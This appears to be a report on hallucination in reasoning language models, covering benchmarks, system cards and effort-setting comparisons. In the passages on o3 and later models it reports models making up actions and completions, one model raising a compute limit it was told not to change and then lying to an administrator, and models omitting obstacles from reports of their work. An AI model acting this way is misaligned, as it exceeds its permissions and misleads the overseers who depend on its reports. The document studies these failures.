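| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking and web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With web search, both models rarely cited nonexistent papers or got their details wrong. Unsupported content was much more persistent, especially for GPT-5.2. The researchers think this is partly because the models could not open PDF files from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, which are easier to read online. A model that finds a paper but can't read it may fill in the content from memory and cite the paper for it. This error is harder to notice than an invented reference,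 because the reader has to open the source and look for the claim.

### More reasoning, more claims

Fan and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned when answering the legal questions without web search. The judge checked at most five claims per reply, so the totals in the last column can't exceed 1,500.

| Model and reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Different references | Claims checked |
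|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 46.4% | 647 | 1,267 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 28.8% | 798 | 1,449 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 33.5% | 882 | 1,472 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 25.7% | 920 | 1,477 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 46.2% | 734 | 1,184 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium | 44.7% | 895 | 1,389 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 44.8% | 1,073 | 1,454 |

GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell considerably with a little reasoning, rose again at medium effort, and was lowest at high effort. Claude's rate hardly changed. Fan and colleagues suggest that more reasoning leads to longer, more detailed answers, with more opportunities for error. Making more claims doesn't by itself raise the share that are hallucinated, but the additional claims may be more specific and so harder to get right.

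When replies make more claims, the reader gets more false or unsupported ones even if the rate stays the same. Claude's hallucination rate fell by 1.4 points between low and high effort, but the number of hallucinated claims among those checked rose from about 547 to 651. The full replies may have contained more, because the judge stopped at five claims per reply.

Errors also carried over between turns. In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a first reply appeared again later. Chain-of-Verification hides the draft to avoid a similar problem, in which the model repeats mistakes from its own earlier text. In programming, hallucination rates fell over the conversation, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

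In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions to find out when models abstain. Some questions were about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and others used the same wording to ask about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more false answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that models have seen traces of the obscure items in training, which gives a guess some chance of being right. Thinking made GPT-5.2 abstain significantly more, particularly on obscure items, but made DeepSeek's model abstain less.

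## What released reasoning models show

Companies that release a model often publish a system card, which describes the model and reports its safety test results. OpenAI's cards include hallucination rates for widely used models. These rates are harder to interpret than results from experiments that switch thinking on and off in one model, because each release changes many things at once.

### o3 and o4-mini

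OpenAI trained the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning traces and released them in April 2025. Their system card (OpenAI, 2025) compares them with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on PersonQA and SimpleQA. The table gives the card's figures for right and wrong answers. The last column is the remainder, which should be mostly abstentions.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Remainder |
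|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

On PersonQA, o3's error rate was about twice o1's, and o4-mini's was three times o1's. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less. It attributes o3's higher rate to the model making more claims overall, both right and wrong, but says that finding the cause will take more research.

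Consistent with this explanation, o3 left 29 fewer of every 100 PersonQA questions unanswered than o1 did, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses p points, o3 averages 0.59 − 0.33p per question and o1 averages 0.47 − 0.16p, so o3 scores higher only if p is below about 0.7.

These results show that a new reasoning model can recall more facts than an older one and still make more false claims. They don't show that reasoning makes models confabulate, because o1 also reasons before answering. Right-or-wrong rewards would encourage both the recall and the false claims, but the card doesn't describe how OpenAI scored abstentions during training. It also doesn't specify whether the models could browse the web in these tests, but they probably couldn't, since GPT-5 with thinking and web search answers about 95% of SimpleQA correctly.

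o3 also confabulated about its own work. Transluce, an independent research lab, reported that it invented actions it had not taken. OpenAI, in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), later acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had completed tasks when it hadn't, or made up prior experiences.

The o3 card describes a related case from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. A model had 100 computing credits and instructions not to change that limit. It raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo had strongly nudged the model to pursue its goal, so the case doesn't show how common such claims are in ordinary use. But the model had just made the change, so its false claim probably had little to do with missing knowledge or failed recall.

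### GPT-5 and its predecessors

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, combines a fast model, gpt-5-main, with a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. A router chooses between them. OpenAI compared gpt-5-main with GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking with o3. Comparing all four models also gives a rough idea of what reasoning added in each generation.

One test used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. A language model with web access checked the replies for factual errors. People who checked the same claims agreed with the model 75% of the time. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the model tended to find more real errors than the people did.

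LongFact and FActScore instead test long answers. LongFact covers broad concepts and specific objects, such as people or places, while FActScore covers biographies. To grade the answers, o3 listed their factual claims and checked them on the web in batches of ten.

The table shows error rates, so lower is better. The LongFact and FActScore values for GPT-4o and gpt-5-main are inferred from the order of the data in OpenAI's chart.

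| Test and measure | GPT-4o, direct | o3, reasoning | gpt-5-main, direct | gpt-5-thinking, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations, browsing on: replies with a major error | 20.6% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 4.8% |
| ChatGPT conversations, browsing on: claims with any error | 12.9% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| SimpleQA, browsing off: wrong answers | 52% | 46% | 47% | 40% |
| FActScore, browsing off: false claims | 5.6% | 24.2% | 6.9% | 3.7% |
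| LongFact objects, browsing off: false claims | 1.1% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

In the ChatGPT conversations, o3 did about as well as GPT-4o, but gpt-5-thinking made major errors in fewer than half as many replies as gpt-5-main. OpenAI also counted more correct claims per reply for gpt-5-thinking, an average of 7.2 compared with 5.9 for gpt-5-main, so the model didn't avoid errors by saying less. o3 averaged 7.7 correct claims, but its error rate implies roughly one incorrect claim per reply, compared with one in every three replies for gpt-5-thinking.

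Reasoning models also did better on SimpleQA. In each generation, the reasoning model's share of wrong answers was 6 or 7 percentage points lower than the direct model's, and its share of right answers was 9 or 10 points higher. It abstained slightly less, so it reduced errors by answering more questions correctly. This agrees with the experiments in which thinking helped a single model recall facts it had stored.

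Reasoning looks much worse on long answers. When o3 wrote biographies without browsing, 24.2% of its claims were false, about four times the apparent rate for GPT-4o. Length may explain part of the difference, since a short, cautious biography can have a low error rate.

OpenAI emphasizes that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on these long-form tests. Its figures without browsing support this, but they also suggest that o3 did unusually badly. On LongFact, gpt-5-thinking was no more accurate than the two models that answered directly.

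o3 and gpt-5-thinking both reason, and they were right about equally often on SimpleQA (54% and 55%), so neither reasoning itself nor greater knowledge is likely to explain why gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors. A likelier cause is that OpenAI trained GPT-5 specifically to browse effectively and to hallucinate less when relying on memory.

OpenAI found that browsing lowered the share of false claims in the biographies from 24.2% to 5.7% for o3 and from 3.7% to 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking. The newer model was therefore more accurate without browsing than o3 was with it. Citations from memory were still unreliable. Human Progress describes an outside test in which GPT-5, without internet access, fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o but still got them wrong 39% of the time.

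### Admitting that a task is impossible

OpenAI also trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks the model could not fully complete. Some coding tasks needed hardware or network access that the model didn't have. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or removed an image the user was asking about. It rewarded the model for admitting it couldn't do what the user wanted.

The tests placed models in similar situations. The table shows how often graders classified a reply as deceptive, for example because the model described an image that wasn't there.

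| Situation | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing tool doesn't work | 61% | 11% |
| Image is missing | 87% | 9% |

These are among the largest improvements in the card, and they came from rewarding a model for saying what it could not do. However, the training tasks closely resembled the tests, and the model improved much less at abstaining in general. On AbstentionBench, an outside set of underspecified and unanswerable questions, gpt-5-thinking recognized 53% of the cases where it should abstain, compared with 44% for o3.

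### Newer OpenAI models

OpenAI has also reported improvements in models that don't reason at length. One is GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) contrasts it with GPT-5.5 Thinking, which OpenAI designed for slower, more analytical answers. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations in which users had flagged factual errors (Peters, 2026).

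In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced an updated version of its reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol that it had tuned to be more reliable with facts. The update also added a slider for how much the model thinks.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are smaller and cheaper than its GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026), OpenAI tested them on real conversations in which users had flagged errors. GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor and was nearly as reliable as Astra. At higher effort settings, which let a model reason for longer, Luna matched GPT-5.6 Sol. This implies extra reasoning helped Luna, but the article doesn't specify the error rates or whether browsing was on.

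A test of this kind can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 prompts wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. On a test made up of the first model's 10 errors, the second model will make half as many mistakes, although the two are equally accurate. The size of this effect depends on which models made the errors that users flagged. OpenAI's October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), again uses cases that users flagged.

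BusinessToday's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports that the next version, GPT 6.1 Sol, lowered factual errors further, from 11.4% to 7.7% at low reasoning effort. OpenAI chose difficult prompts for this test and cautions that the rates don't represent typical use. If both figures come from the low setting, longer thinking is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Models have improved less steadily in how they report on their work. Help Net Security says that GPT-6 Sol and Luna did better than their GPT-5.6 counterparts on tests that included misleading claims about coding. But OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. Such omissions can leave a user believing that a task went better than it did,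 though they aren't false claims in themselves.

### An independent test

Developers choose their own tests and usually compare a new model with their older ones. An independent benchmark can compare models from different companies on the same questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

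The net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and leaves abstentions at zero. On a scale from −100 to 100, it equals

100 × (C − W),

where C and W are again the shares of right and wrong answers. A model that gets half the questions right and half wrong scores 0, and so does one that always abstains. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the conditional hallucination rate, W / (1 − C), with partial answers counted among those that aren't correct.

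As of 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy. Figures marked with an asterisk are approximate because they are calculated from the published ones.

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
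| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 59%* | 5%* | 37%* | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 68% | 22%* | 10%* | 69%* | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more questions in 100 right than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong. o3 and o1 show the same trade-off, as do o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. The extra right answers outweigh the extra wrong ones only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The label on the Claude entry mentions a fallback, so a second model may answer some of the questions.

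Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three, which are all 46 or higher. It must therefore get no more than about half of the questions right and decline most of the others.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require reasoning or much knowledge. In September 2026, on the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B without reasoning. The model's name suggests it has about a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so it probably didn't know much. It presumably abstained on nearly everything it didn't know. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis also listed Claude 4.5 Haiku without reasoning among the models with the lowest rates, at 25%.

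The best models have still improved a great deal. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, while OpenAI and xAI did well mainly because of their models' accuracy. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the original test. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it and scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

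Models could also improve by memorizing the public questions. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing 86 models' scores on public and private questions. The models scored 0.2 points lower on the public ones on average, so memorization doesn't seem to explain the results.

### More effort in the same model

Artificial Analysis lists some models at more than one effort setting. Comparing the same model at different settings avoids most of the problems of comparing different models. The table shows pairs from three copies of its results. The first two rows use the original test and the last uses version 1.1. Artificial Analysis published the GPT-5.5 figures in April 2026.

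| Model | Measure | Less effort | More effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Accuracy | 56% (high) | 57% (xhigh) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Net score | 44 (high) | 43 (xhigh) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Accuracy | 67% (xhigh) | 68% (max) |

More effort raised accuracy by one point for two models and lowered GPT-6 Astra's net score by one point. Differences this small could be due to rounding or chance. The results fit what Zhao and colleagues found with older models, which rarely became much more accurate when they thought for longer. But each pair compares a lot of thinking with even more, so the table can't show what a model gains from thinking compared with not thinking.

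HalluHard compares two models from 2025 with reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning made much less difference there than the change from o3 to gpt-5-thinking made on long answers. But testing the same model with and without reasoning is better evidence of what reasoning itself does than any comparison between generations.

### Staying faithful to documents

Answering from a supplied document is a different task because the model doesn't need to recall the facts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers both AA-Omniscience and the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model leaderboard, which ranks models by how often the source document supports their summaries.

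Harvey LAB-AA tests faithfulness in legal work. A model reads case documents and produces material such as a memo or a deposition summary. The 120 private tasks come from 24 areas of legal practice. In the older version, one language model graded the work against a list of criteria. Version 1.1 uses a panel of three judges and also checks the work against the source documents. A memo that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination now gets no credit.

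OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as many of these tasks as Claude Fable 5.2. A model can fail a task by inventing a fact or by missing one, so this result doesn't show that Astra hallucinated half as much. For example, a model that meets all the criteria in 80% of tasks but adds a material hallucination in half of those has a pass rate of 40%, the same as a model that never hallucinates but meets the criteria in only 40% of tasks. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models come from two companies.

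### What changes between models

Results reported under the same model name can change over time. In the April 2025 system card, o3 answered 49% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 51% incorrectly. In the GPT-5 system card four months later, it answered 54% correctly and 46% incorrectly. OpenAI notes that it takes comparison values from the latest versions of its live models, so they may differ from values published at launch. The 5-point fall in o3's error rate is almost as large as the 6-point difference between o3 and gpt-5-thinking on the same test.

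Differences between generations can also come from a larger model, new training data, better tools or a reward that gives credit for abstaining. OpenAI's descriptions of its training seldom separate these causes. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, for instance, says that OpenAI trained the two models "with similar methods as GPT‑6 Astra" and that they share the advances behind Astra's factuality, but it doesn't identify which methods reduced the errors or whether any involved search or learned values.

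The GPT-5 card mentions a setting, gpt-5-thinking-pro, that may work somewhat like search. It runs gpt-5-thinking with what OpenAI calls parallel test-time compute, which probably means making several attempts at once. OpenAI didn't repeat its safety tests, including those for hallucination, in this setting because it considered gpt-5-thinking's results a strong proxy. That assumption is doubtful for factual questions, because choosing among several attempts can change how often a model is wrong and how often it abstains.
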